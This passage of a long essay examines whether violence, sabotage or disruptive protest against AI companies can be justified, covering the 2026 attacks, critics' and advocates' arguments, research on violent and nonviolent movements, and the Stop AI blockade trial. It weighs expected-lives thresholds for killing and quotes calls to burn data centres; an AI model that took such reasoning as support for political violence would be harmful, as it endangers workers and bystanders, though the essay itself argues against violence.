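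The broken windows are minor damage compared with extinction, but whether breaking them was proportionate depends on the harm it averted, and there is no sign that it averted any. The vandals could say that each attack adds to a larger campaign. Wilkins reports that opposition to AI data centres in the United States had put some $130 billion of investment at risk by mid-August. But that figure predates the Montreal attack and includes the effects of ordinary protest, so it is weak evidence that vandalism works. It may even suggest that people can obstruct the industry without damaging property.

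Arridge's argument also fits pipelines better than AI laboratories. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to climate change, so a saboteur who stops some oil from being burned may prevent some harm even if every other pipeline keeps running, though less if other suppliers make up the shortfall. An AI catastrophe might instead come from whichever company first builds a system it cannot control, and wrecking one laboratory could merely change which company that is. Sabotage would make more difference if only one project were close to building such a system, but an outsider would seldom know that.

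### Fire, confrontation and imitation

People who attack a building they believe is empty can be wrong. In 1970, opponents of the Vietnam War bombed a University of Wisconsin building that housed an army mathematics centre. They chose the middle of the night, but the explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who was working late and had no part in the army's research. A break-in carries less risk than a bomb, but a guard may confront the intruders, and either side may panic.

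The Earth Liberation Front, a loose network of radical environmentalists, set many fires in the United States in the 1990s and 2000s without killing anyone, so sabotage doesn't always end in death. But fire still endangers cleaners, guards and firefighters, and anyone who uses it must count that risk when judging whether the damage is proportionate. Spraying a slogan on a wall carries almost none of that risk, so it would be unfair to treat all attacks on property alike.

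Escalation is harder to assess. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found American adults who fear technology are more likely to support political violence. This is a correlation, and most people who fear technology or support violence never attack anyone. GNET argues that anti-technology posts on social media could still help lead some people towards violence. The shooting in Indianapolis and the firebombing in San Francisco came months before the broken windows in Montreal, so the events of 2026 did not simply progress from vandalism to attempted murder.

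A vandal is not responsible for every later crime by someone who shares her opinions, but she bears more responsibility for a crime she called for. Whoever wrote "burn the data centers" on a wall in Montreal was inviting strangers to start fires, and had no control over which buildings they would choose or whether they would check for people inside.

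## Why leading voices on AI risk reject violence, and whether their reasons hold

Within days of the attack on Sam Altman's home, critics blamed it on people who warn about human extinction. According to NonZero Newsletter, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, linked the attack to the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" held by "the Doomers". Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the attack the logical outcome of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* counted two attempts on Altman in one weekend, although Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* says OpenAI called the second incident, a shooting near his property, unrelated.

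Other critics complained that people who fear AI were too peaceful. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, collected examples from social media in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). One person wrote that if Altman is likely to cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified". Another asked a campaigner why she was posting online instead of bombing a data centre. Several said that anyone who expects AI to kill everyone but condemns violence must be a coward or a fraud. Mowshowitz sees this as a trap, because he would be dangerous if he endorsed violence, and his critics say they can ignore him if he rejects it.

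### The charge of inconsistency

The critics argue that someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone ought to be violent, because preventing everyone's death would justify violence and violence would help to prevent it. If she isn't violent, they conclude that she doesn't really believe what she claims to.

The last step, from failing to act to not believing, is weak even if the rest is right. Many people believe they ought to give much more to charity and don't, and nobody concludes that they secretly think famine is harmless. But most of the people accused of inconsistency deny that they have a duty to use violence, either because it would be wrong even if it helped or because it would not help. An absolutist about killing can give the first reason without knowing anything about the AI industry, while a consequentialist can give only the second.

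The charge would also apply to many other people. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Platformer, Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If such beliefs committed people to violence, hundreds of professors would be either planning it or lying about what they think, and it is far more likely that the argument is wrong.

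Some opponents of AI regulation seem to conclude that the danger cannot be real because believing in it might lead to violence. Yudkowsky mocks this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, arguing that a claim can be true even if someone could use it to argue for violence. He compares AI with nuclear weapons. In 1945, many people expected that if every country got the bomb, someone would eventually use it. They worked for decades on agreements to limit the spread of the weapons rather than attacking uranium mine owners to prove their sincerity, because such attacks would not have changed any government's reasons for wanting a bomb.

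### Why stopping one person or company would not stop AI

Yudkowsky's main reply is that no act of individual violence could save humanity, so nobody has to choose between their morals and everyone's survival. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used. No single researcher holds a secret that the technology depends on, either. If one of them choked on a chicken bone, Yudkowsky writes, somebody else would find another piece of the puzzle a few months later.

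Yudkowsky contrasts this with causes in which partial success counts. Stopping one coal-fired power station from being built leaves the world slightly cooler than it would have been. But he thinks that if 5% of AI research were shut down, everybody would still die, only slightly later. The delay would be less than 5%, because the speed of research is not proportional to the number of people doing it.

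This explains why he thinks the probability of extinction is irrelevant to whether violence makes sense. He asks how sure you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies. It doesn't matter how sure you are, since killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A reader objected that nobody tempted to attack Altman would recognise herself in this example, because Altman, unlike a puppy, has some influence on the danger. The reader suggested comparing her to someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer, which is a better comparison because the target has a real but small connection to the harm.

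On the expected-lives reading, however, Yudkowsky's reply is not enough. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, a killing needs to reduce the risk of extinction by only one in eight million to meet it. Because other people would carry on Altman's work, killing him would make very little difference to the risk, but this can't show that the difference would be smaller than one in eight million. Someone who accepts this reading needs a further reason to think that violence would do more harm than good. On the likely-rescue reading, Yudkowsky's reply is enough by itself, because a killing that leaves thousands of other people working on the same technology is far from likely to save the world.

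Yudkowsky also tells young people who are tempted by violence to notice who is taunting them. Some enthusiasts for faster AI development had been daring their opponents to turn violent, and he infers that they expected to gain from it, because anyone who thought violence would stop AI would be afraid to encourage it. This is good advice for anyone being goaded, but the taunts are weak evidence about the effects of violence. People who taunt strangers online may simply enjoy it, and they are no better than anyone else at predicting politics.

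### The predicted backlash

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay written before the attack on Altman's home, argues that violence would also increase the danger from AI. Companies would cite security to keep more of their research secret, cancel outside audits and treat worried employees as threats. Executives who feared for their lives might hurry to finish their systems. Politicians would cancel meetings with anyone connected to AI safety, and security agencies could take over decisions that legislatures now debate in public.

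The essay's most important prediction is that the Chinese government, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would stop dealing with any movement associated with such violence. If only an international agreement can stop dangerous AI, the United States and China must both take part. An attacker might therefore slow down one company but ruin the only plan that could have stopped all of them.

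The essay also answers people who think they have nothing left to lose. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 98% and her act raises it to 99%, the extra percentage point amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The essay argues that she could also make outcomes worse than extinction more likely by provoking a struggle in which powerful people use AI to threaten their enemies.

These predictions are plausible, but the essay offers little evidence for them and leaves out the other side. In the discussion below it, the author said he had asked two AI systems to look for mistakes. One suggested that he set out the best case for violence, but he declined, partly because he feared readers would think he meant it. A reader pointed out that people who support terrorism are unlikely to correct him. His reluctance is understandable, but we learn less from a long list of bad effects than we would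 if someone had looked equally hard for good ones.

Events since April 2026 support some of the predictions better than others. The essay predicted that critics would blame the whole movement for one person's act, and Lehane and Krishnan did so almost at once. It also predicted that a single act would permanently brand the movement as extremist, but this does not seem to have happened. Franzen reports that in September Dario Amodei called on companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the development of advanced AI. In the same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Insiders were evidently still able to voice their fears, and at least one company leader was sympathetic. However, the attack on Altman's home injured nobody, and the response to a murder could be much harsher.

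### Would delay be worth having?

The critics' best rejoinder is that violence might be useful even if it only slowed AI down. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argued that if Google were leading the race and its laboratory closed, the world might gain months in which to pass laws or learn how to make AI safe. The reader was defending local efforts in general, not violence, but an attacker could make the same argument. Yudkowsky admits that shutting down some of the research would gain a little time, so he can't reply that delay is impossible.

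The reply to this reader was that some local efforts help to build a coalition capable of acting worldwide, while political violence makes one harder to build. Suppose governments have a 20% chance of agreeing on a treaty in time, and each month of delay adds half a percentage point. If an attack gains a month but lowers the chance by a full point because governments become less willing to listen, the net loss is half a point. If only a treaty can prevent extinction, that loss means 40 million more expected deaths. These numbers are invented, and someone could choose others that favour the attack. But an attacker usually wants the extra time for persuading governments, and violence makes them harder to persuade.

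A critic could argue that delaying extinction is valuable even if nobody uses the time to prevent it. If everyone is certain to die, a month's delay gives eight billion people one more month each. That adds up to more than 650 million years of life, far more than any victim would lose. Whether this could justify killing someone depends on whether such small benefits can be added together to reach a threshold. Brennan requires at least one beneficiary to have as much at stake as the victim. That would exclude the extra months, because nobody gains more than one and the victim might lose decades. Anyone who thinks enough headaches can outweigh a death would find the months harder to exclude. The argument also assumes that extinction is certain and that the attack would delay it, and the attacker can't know either.

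Critics of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* asked why it focused on attacks on researchers, when a violent group might attack infrastructure instead. Sabotage that hurts nobody is easier to justify than an attack on a person, but governments would probably treat it as a security threat too. The essay also points out that hospitals, emergency services and banks share data centres and cloud providers with AI companies, so a saboteur who thinks she is damaging only computers could cut off patients' care.

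The same critic doubted that violence would discredit peaceful advocates, because a separate faction would carry it out and would want to distinguish itself from them. He thought radical environmentalists had done little harm to the mainstream climate movement. The aftermath of the attack on Altman's home gives some reason to doubt that the public would tell the two groups apart, since critics have a reason to ignore the difference. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, complains that online commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". It says that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which earned him a warning because it was ambiguous. He had no role in the organisation, took part in none of its campaigns and went to none of its events.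 Even so, Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both groups faced questions.

### Refusals that do not depend on results

Mowshowitz agrees that violence would not work, and adds that political violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". His only exception is the state's enforcement of the law.

If violence would be wrong even when it worked, a person can expect extinction and still refuse to be violent without inconsistency, which answers the critics directly. But Mowshowitz mostly asserts the rule instead of arguing for it, and some of his readers thought it far too broad. One pointed out that people have used violence to found states and to overthrow corrupt ones. Taken literally, the rule also implies that the German officers who tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in 1944 acted wrongly, which hardly anyone believes. The rule is more convincing if it applies only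 to people who can vote out their government and get a hearing in court. A person could accept that narrower rule without deciding what a citizen of a dictatorship may do.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also condemned the attack without mentioning its effects. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), he called it "a despicable and utterly indefensible act". This was a short statement made on the day of the crime, so it would be unfair to read into it a theory of when moral constraints give way. But supporters can at least conclude from "utterly indefensible" that he would not have welcomed a more successful attack.

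PauseAI gives more of a reason, saying that it exists because everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family, and that violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for". On this account, its members must not hurt anyone because of the same concern for people that makes them want to stop AI. This resembles Johnson's argument that constraints and thresholds both come from respect for persons, though Johnson uses it to show that a constraint can be overridden. If eight billion people deserve to be safe, one could ask whether protecting them might justify harming one person. PauseAI's condemnation of "all forms of violence" implies that it would not, but its appeal to safety doesn't settle the question.

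PauseAI also argues on practical grounds that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without organised, peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. The suspect had spent two years on PauseAI's server and a moderator had cautioned him, but if the prosecutors are right, he turned to violence anyway. This one failure is not much evidence against the argument, because nobody can count the people who joined a protest and lost interest in doing something worse.

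### Words that imply liability

Condemning violence may not be enough if the rest of what an advocate says seems to justify it. Mowshowitz thinks nearly all the prominent people who fear extinction from AI have behaved well, but he criticises a few for calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", or for saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He wants them to stop even if they think these statements are accurate. He also objects to how PauseAI responded to the attack, when it described itself as the peaceful path the world needs in order to avoid such extremes. He thinks such talk risks inflaming people for little benefit.

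He does not want anyone to play down the danger. He thinks people may say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, as long as they believe it. He sees this as a claim about cause and effect, whereas calling someone a mass murderer assigns blame. A reader replied that the two are hard to separate. Courts punish drunk drivers who kill people unintentionally, because anyone could have foreseen the risk.

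The reader is right that a person can be to blame for a result she did not intend, but Mowshowitz's distinction still matters because calling a developer a murderer implies that she is liable to defensive force. A listener who takes the word literally can then justify an attack without appealing to a threshold. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes reasoned this way, arguing that if you really think Altman is going to kill children, it makes sense to hurt him. An advocate who believes that developers are reckless can explain why and call for laws to stop them, which is more accurate than calling them murderers and harder to use to justify violence.

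### If violence did work

The argument from ineffectiveness leaves open what people should do if violence *were* effective. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* reported that some people had taken Yudkowsky to mean that terrorism would be worth it if it worked. Yudkowsky denied having said so and linked to his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argued there that people are prone to convince themselves that seizing power or breaking a rule would be for everyone's good, so they should keep certain rules even when breaking them seems to have better results. He limits this claim to humans because he allows that a mind without these weaknesses might not need such rules.

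The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell similarly argues in *The train to crazy town* (2026) that people should follow ordinary moral constraints because their calculations are so unreliable that a plausible case for a harmful act is likely to be wrong. Others who worry about AI often say more bluntly that people who think they are the exception are nearly always mistaken.

This is a better answer than arguing only that violence is ineffective, because it also applies to people who believe they have found a method that works. But like other consequentialist defences of rules, it doesn't work against someone who can be sure she is the exception, as she could be in a hypothetical case where one terrible act is certain to save humanity.

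The replies differ most in what they imply about such a case:

| Reply | Kind of reason | If violence would certainly prevent extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one person or company cannot stop AI (*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*) | Practical, and open to all three views | No longer applies |
| Violence would provoke a backlash (*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*) | Consequentialist | No longer applies |
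| People misjudge when to break rules (Chappell) | Consequentialist defence of constraints | No longer applies if the person can be sure |
| Everyone deserves to be safe (PauseAI) | A constraint, absolutist as worded | Still forbids violence as worded |
| Violence is immoral even if effective (Mowshowitz) | Absolutist as worded | Still forbids violence |

None of these replies includes a threshold, but a threshold deontologist could use most of them, because for her the moral and practical reasons are connected. If an attack is unlikely to save anyone, nothing overrides the constraint against it, so she can say both that it is wrong and that it would not work. If she were asked about a case in which violence was certain to save everyone, she would have to admit that it might be permissible. That admission sounds alarming in an interview, which may be one reason public figures avoid it.

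Nate Soares seems to be making a practical argument when, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he rejects the idea that talking about extinction incites violence: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." He is right, and this is useful to tell someone whose fear is growing. But the argument depends on violence being a bad strategy, so by itself it would not be enough to dissuade a person who believed she had found a good one.

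### Why advocates give both reasons

Some critics say that anyone who explains why violence would fail must be willing to use it if it would succeed. Mowshowitz calls this perhaps the worst argument of all. He says people focus on effectiveness because listeners might not already know that violence would fail, whereas nearly everyone agrees that it is immoral.

Suppose someone asks a surgeon with five dying patients why she doesn't kill a healthy patient for his organs. She could answer that it would be murder, and also that his blood group doesn't match theirs. The second answer doesn't show that she would operate if the blood groups matched, since she might give it because the person asking has already said he doesn't care about murder. An advocate faces a similar problem with a young man who has convinced himself that morality no longer matters because the world is ending. Telling him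 that violence is evil may achieve nothing, but showing him that it would help the AI companies might stop him.

But if the surgeon talked *only* about blood groups, her patients would have reason to be nervous. The reader who reported Yudkowsky's answer similarly said that ordinary people are uneasy when they hear a long argument that terrorism would not work instead of a plain statement that it is wrong, because someone who reasons in an unfamiliar way might one day convince herself to do anything. He was uneasy too, because he was not certain that the usual rules would hold in the most extreme situations, though he saw a case that people most need to be able to trust one another when the world is in danger.

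Giving both moral and practical reasons against violence deals with this problem better than giving either alone. Platformer called the attacks "terrifying, morally wrong, and completely ineffectual", and it would be strange to accuse its columnist of secretly favouring attacks that work. Shapira likewise says that he believes the risk of extinction is urgent and that he absolutely rejects lawless violence. The moral reason still applies if a new theory about how to stop AI makes violence look effective, and the practical reason can persuade someone who no longer listens to moral ones. Advocates who want the public's trust should probably put the moral reason first, since the public has cause to worry about what they would do if they changed their minds about tactics.

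## What research on other movements says about violence and disruption

Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz both predict that violence would not stop AI, and evidence about other movements could support or weaken that prediction. Political scientists and psychologists have compared violent and peaceful movements in some detail, but hardly any of those movements were trying to stop a technology.

### Campaigns to overthrow governments

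Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Opponents of political violence, including members of the protest group Stop AI, have cited this research ever since.

A campaign was included only if it had a major political goal, nearly always to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. It counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Most of the violent cases came from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The nonviolent cases came from the literature on peaceful movements, and experts on nonviolent conflict checked the list.

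Stephan and Chenoweth think nonviolent campaigns do better because more people are willing to join them and because a government that attacks unarmed crowds loses support, sometimes among its own soldiers. Their data only weakly support the claim about soldiers. Security forces defected in 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones, but in their statistical model nonviolent methods had no significant effect on defections.

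*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extends the count to 2019. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended by then, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. Both kinds have succeeded less often since 2010, but the decline has been steeper for violent campaigns, only 8% of which have succeeded, compared with fewer than 34% of nonviolent ones. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements themselves. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7% of a country's population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and recent movements have relied too heavily on demonstrations and too little on strikes.

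### What the success rates leave out

Historical records may omit a peaceful campaign that the police crush in its first month, but they usually include a failed war. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that this could inflate the measured success rate of nonviolent campaigns. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq later identified 13 South American campaigns that he thought they had missed. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

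In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) tested how much such omissions matter. He reran the statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book and got the same numbers, but the advantage of nonviolence was statistically significant in only some of the models. In his simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. He concludes that the evidence is inconclusive, not that civil resistance doesn't work. The evidence doesn't suggest that violence works better, either. In an extreme test, Chenoweth and Stephan treated half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violence still did not come out ahead.

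Another criticism is that the "violent" category is essentially warfare. Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims* (2025) quotes the writer Benjamin Case making this point. The figures compare armed struggle with civilian struggle, so they are weak evidence about a mostly unarmed movement in which some people riot. Alexei Anisin counted such movements separately in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) and added cases going back to 1800. He found that 48% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 61% of campaigns that used unarmed violence and 30% of fully violent ones.

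Anisin's figures count against the claim that violence never helps. They do not show that the riots caused the successes, because a large, angry movement is more likely both to win and to include people who throw stones. The same doubt applies to the success of peaceful campaigns, which may choose peaceful methods because they already have wide support.

Terrorism is a closer comparison to one person throwing a firebomb at a house than civil war or mass riots are, and its record is poor. A 2006 study by the political scientist Max Abrahms found that 28 terrorist groups achieved their policy goals only 7% of the time. According to Stephan and Chenoweth, he also found that groups lost public support if they attacked civilians rather than soldiers or police. Even 7% may overstate what the violence achieved, since a group can get what it wanted for other reasons. But some of these groups had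 goals that no method was likely to achieve.

### Why AI is a different kind of target

A dictator can fall within days if soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying him, but the development of advanced AI does not depend on any one person or company. A campaign against AI also needs to get existing governments to pass laws and sign a treaty, not to remove them. Stephan and Chenoweth left out major social and economic campaigns, such as the American civil rights movement.

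In *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era*, Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) collected a newer dataset of 1,452 movements from 1789 to 2019, including many that wanted to reform a political system without overthrowing it. They matched countries where a movement began with similar countries where none did. Ten years after a nonviolent movement began, a country scored about 0.075 higher than expected on a 0-to-1 scale of electoral democracy. Violent movements made no detectable difference. Nonviolent movements that demanded institutional reform did about as well as those that wanted to remove a regime.

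However, nonviolent movements had no clear link with democracy before 1900, so their advantage may depend on conditions that could change again. Dahl and colleagues also warn that movements tended to begin where democracy was already deteriorating, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. They excluded campaigns for particular policies and campaigns aimed at anyone other than the state, so a movement to license AI models or close a company's laboratory would not have qualified.

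### Protests and votes in the 1960s

People who want laws on AI need the support of voters, so the effect of protest on elections is more relevant to them than its role in bringing down dictators. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States and the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He compared counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar counties farther away. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

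Places where violence broke out may have differed in other ways, so Wasow also used rainfall. After the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, violence broke out at 137 protests. Rain keeps people indoors, but a wet week in April should not otherwise affect how people vote in November. By comparing wet and dry places, Wasow estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90% white. Rain just before the assassination, or later in the month when there were few protests, had no such effect. Wasow then simulated the election 10,000 times without the violence. Hubert Humphrey, a lead author of the Civil Rights Act, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

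Wasow thinks newspaper coverage explains much of this. Reporters tended to write about civil rights when protesters were peaceful, even if the police attacked them, and about riots and disorder when protesters were violent. An attack on an AI executive could similarly lead reporters to write about security instead of the technology's risks, though the effect might not be as large.

The comparison with the present has limits. Ryan Enos, a political scientist quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, cautions that racial politics were very different in the 1960s and that the riots were far more destructive than recent unrest. Wasow allows that a small number of violent protests might have had a different effect from the more than 750 in his data. Violence has sometimes won concessions. Enos and two colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot made some voters more supportive of spending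 on public schools, and other researchers have linked the 1960s riots to higher welfare spending. Wasow thinks violence can produce such gains but also greatly increases the risk of lasting repression.

### Whether radicals help or harm moderates

An attack that makes people hate the attacker might still help the cause if it makes peaceful campaigners look reasonable. Sociologists call the more extreme groups in a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether such groups help or harm the moderates.

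Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the climate change experiment, participants first read about a group that either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group. Those who had read about the stone-throwing rated their support for the moderates at an average of 73 out of 100, compared with 69 for the others. They supported the first group less than the others did, but were no less supportive of climate policy. Support for the moderates rose when the first group's tactics were extreme, but not when only its demands were.

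Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favours this result, because people read about the two groups in quick succession, which kept the contrast fresh. They also expect the benefit to shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the radicals and the moderates belong together. Commentators tried to do this after the attack on Sam Altman's home, when they called the suspect a PauseAI activist.

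Other researchers have found that extreme tactics reduce support for a movement. In the experiment reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, people who read about actions such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure became less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of measures such as a carbon tax. The more extreme the action, the larger the drop. Support for a moderate group did not rise. In three earlier experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme tactics attracted publicity but reduced support for the cause.

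Several of these experiments classify both blocking a road and wrecking equipment as "extreme", though most people see a large moral difference between them. Studies of disruption without attacks on people find milder backlash. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which participants read about activists who blockaded and spray-painted a property. Participants disliked the activists but did not turn against the wider movement. In a survey experiment on mass blockades, Joly likewise found that people disapproved of the tactic without significantly changing their views of the activists' goals.

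Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the effect Simpson found in experiments can also occur in real campaigns. The study is not evidence about the effects of violence, because Just Stop Oil's supporters climbed onto gantries above the road and did not attack drivers.

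Reviews of this research are inconclusive. A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues combined laboratory experiments in which people read about protests. Nonviolent protest had a small but clear effect, increasing sympathy for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest had an effect close to zero, and the data were compatible with either a small loss or a small gain in sympathy. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, a July 2026 study of German news coverage, describes the evidence on disruptive climate protest as mixed and notes that results often differ by method.

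### Successes that researchers may miss

Researchers who found that violence works might hesitate to publish the result, and journals might hesitate to accept it. Nobody knows how much this has distorted the literature. The experiments also measure sympathy, but violence sometimes works through fear, and a company director who despises an attacker may still resign.

People also tend to stop calling violence "violence" once it has succeeded. Americans remember their revolution as the founding of a country and rarely as successful political violence. Stephan and Chenoweth count victorious rebels as violent, so their figures are less vulnerable to this tendency than popular memory is. But the tendency is a reason to be suspicious of the common saying that violence never achieves anything.

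Very few cases involve attempts to stop a technology, and their outcomes differ. From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines they blamed for low wages and unemployment. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the industry continued to mechanise. In the Basque Country, the separatist group ETA murdered several people working on the Lemóniz nuclear power station, including its chief engineer in 1981. Work stopped the following year, and the station never opened.

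Lemóniz is a counterexample to the claim that such violence always fails, but it is hard to say how much the murders contributed. There had also been huge peaceful protests against the station, and a national moratorium later ended work at other sites that ETA had not attacked, though Spain kept its existing reactors running. At most, the murders helped stop the construction of one power station, which could not be moved, whereas AI researchers can take their knowledge to another company or country.

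### How far to trust the claim that violence fails

We can be very confident that an attack by one person will not stop the development of AI, mostly because companies can easily replace people and equipment, and partly because terrorism has a poor record. Violence would probably also make laws and treaties harder to achieve, though this is less certain. Wasow's results and most of the experiments support this, but some riots have won concessions, and nobody has measured how a murder affects public support for regulating a technology. The effects of peaceful disruption are much more uncertain and could be good or bad.

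On the expected-lives reading, a 1,000-life threshold requires only a one-in-eight-million reduction in risk, which is too small for any study of elections or protests to detect. Someone who accepts that reading would have to rely on which way the evidence leans, and for attacks on people it leans towards harm.

Advocates have a practical reason to describe this evidence accurately. *Nothing to lose or a world to win* (Uysal, 2025) studied three political contexts and found that people were most willing to join confrontational protests if they believed that confrontation works and that violence by protesters is legitimate. Doubts about peaceful methods did not directly predict willingness. If the same is true of people frightened by AI, persuading them that violence is likely to fail could help. But an advocate who tells them that it has never worked may lose their trust when they read about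 Lemóniz.

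## Blockades and trespass at AI companies, and the plea of necessity

Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco area, breaks the law to warn people about AI but rejects violence. It wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing artificial superintelligence. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens its approach to that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and contrasts it with the AI safety movement's habit of working with companies and officials. Chaining a door is far easier to justify than injuring someone, but a San Francisco jury still convicted a Stop AI member for her part in a blockade.

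### The blockades and the trial

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, and from that October its members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. On Saturday, 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed (KQED, *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*), Reichstadter locked the front door with a steel chain. He told onlookers that they had a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to their lives, then sat down in front of the door with several others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for 40 years.

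According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told the protesters they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

Kaufmyn, Kirchner and Reichstadter admitted obstructing OpenAI's business. They wanted a trial because a jury would then have to hear about the risk of extinction. In November 2025, a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, but the court quashed the subpoena in December. Early that month, police again arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI, for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away.

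Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. In Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), she said that her lawyer would argue necessity and that she was "willing to accept the consequences". In June 2026 the jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with it, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The Israeli news site ynet reported that the jurors were not persuaded that the danger justified breaking the law. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, so we cannot infer from this one how dangerous the jurors thought AI was.

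She had faced up to a year in jail and received 14 days, which she served in August. Democracy Now! reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development, though Reichstadter had already been jailed while awaiting trial. In the same month, according to Scripps News' *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters* (2026), seven activists who had blocked the bridge over Gaza in 2024 received 30 days and a $1,000 fine.

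The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) quotes the MIT professor Max Tegmark, who found it farcical that Kaufmyn went to jail while company heads who say their products may cause extinction did not. Jenkins's remark seems overblown for people sitting outside a closed office, although a chained door could trap someone in a fire. Tegmark objects to what the law permits AI companies to do, which a jury in a trespass case cannot change.

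Other protesters have since used similar tactics. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office in August after they had occupied it for two hours. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, more than 100 people protested at its San Francisco headquarters. *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (KQED, 2026) reports that some called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, saw police handcuff at least four people for blocking the front doors, including Reichstadter. A police lieutenant told Pho that all four would get a ticket and a court date, so another judge may soon have to consider a plea of necessity.

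### The break with Sam Kirchner

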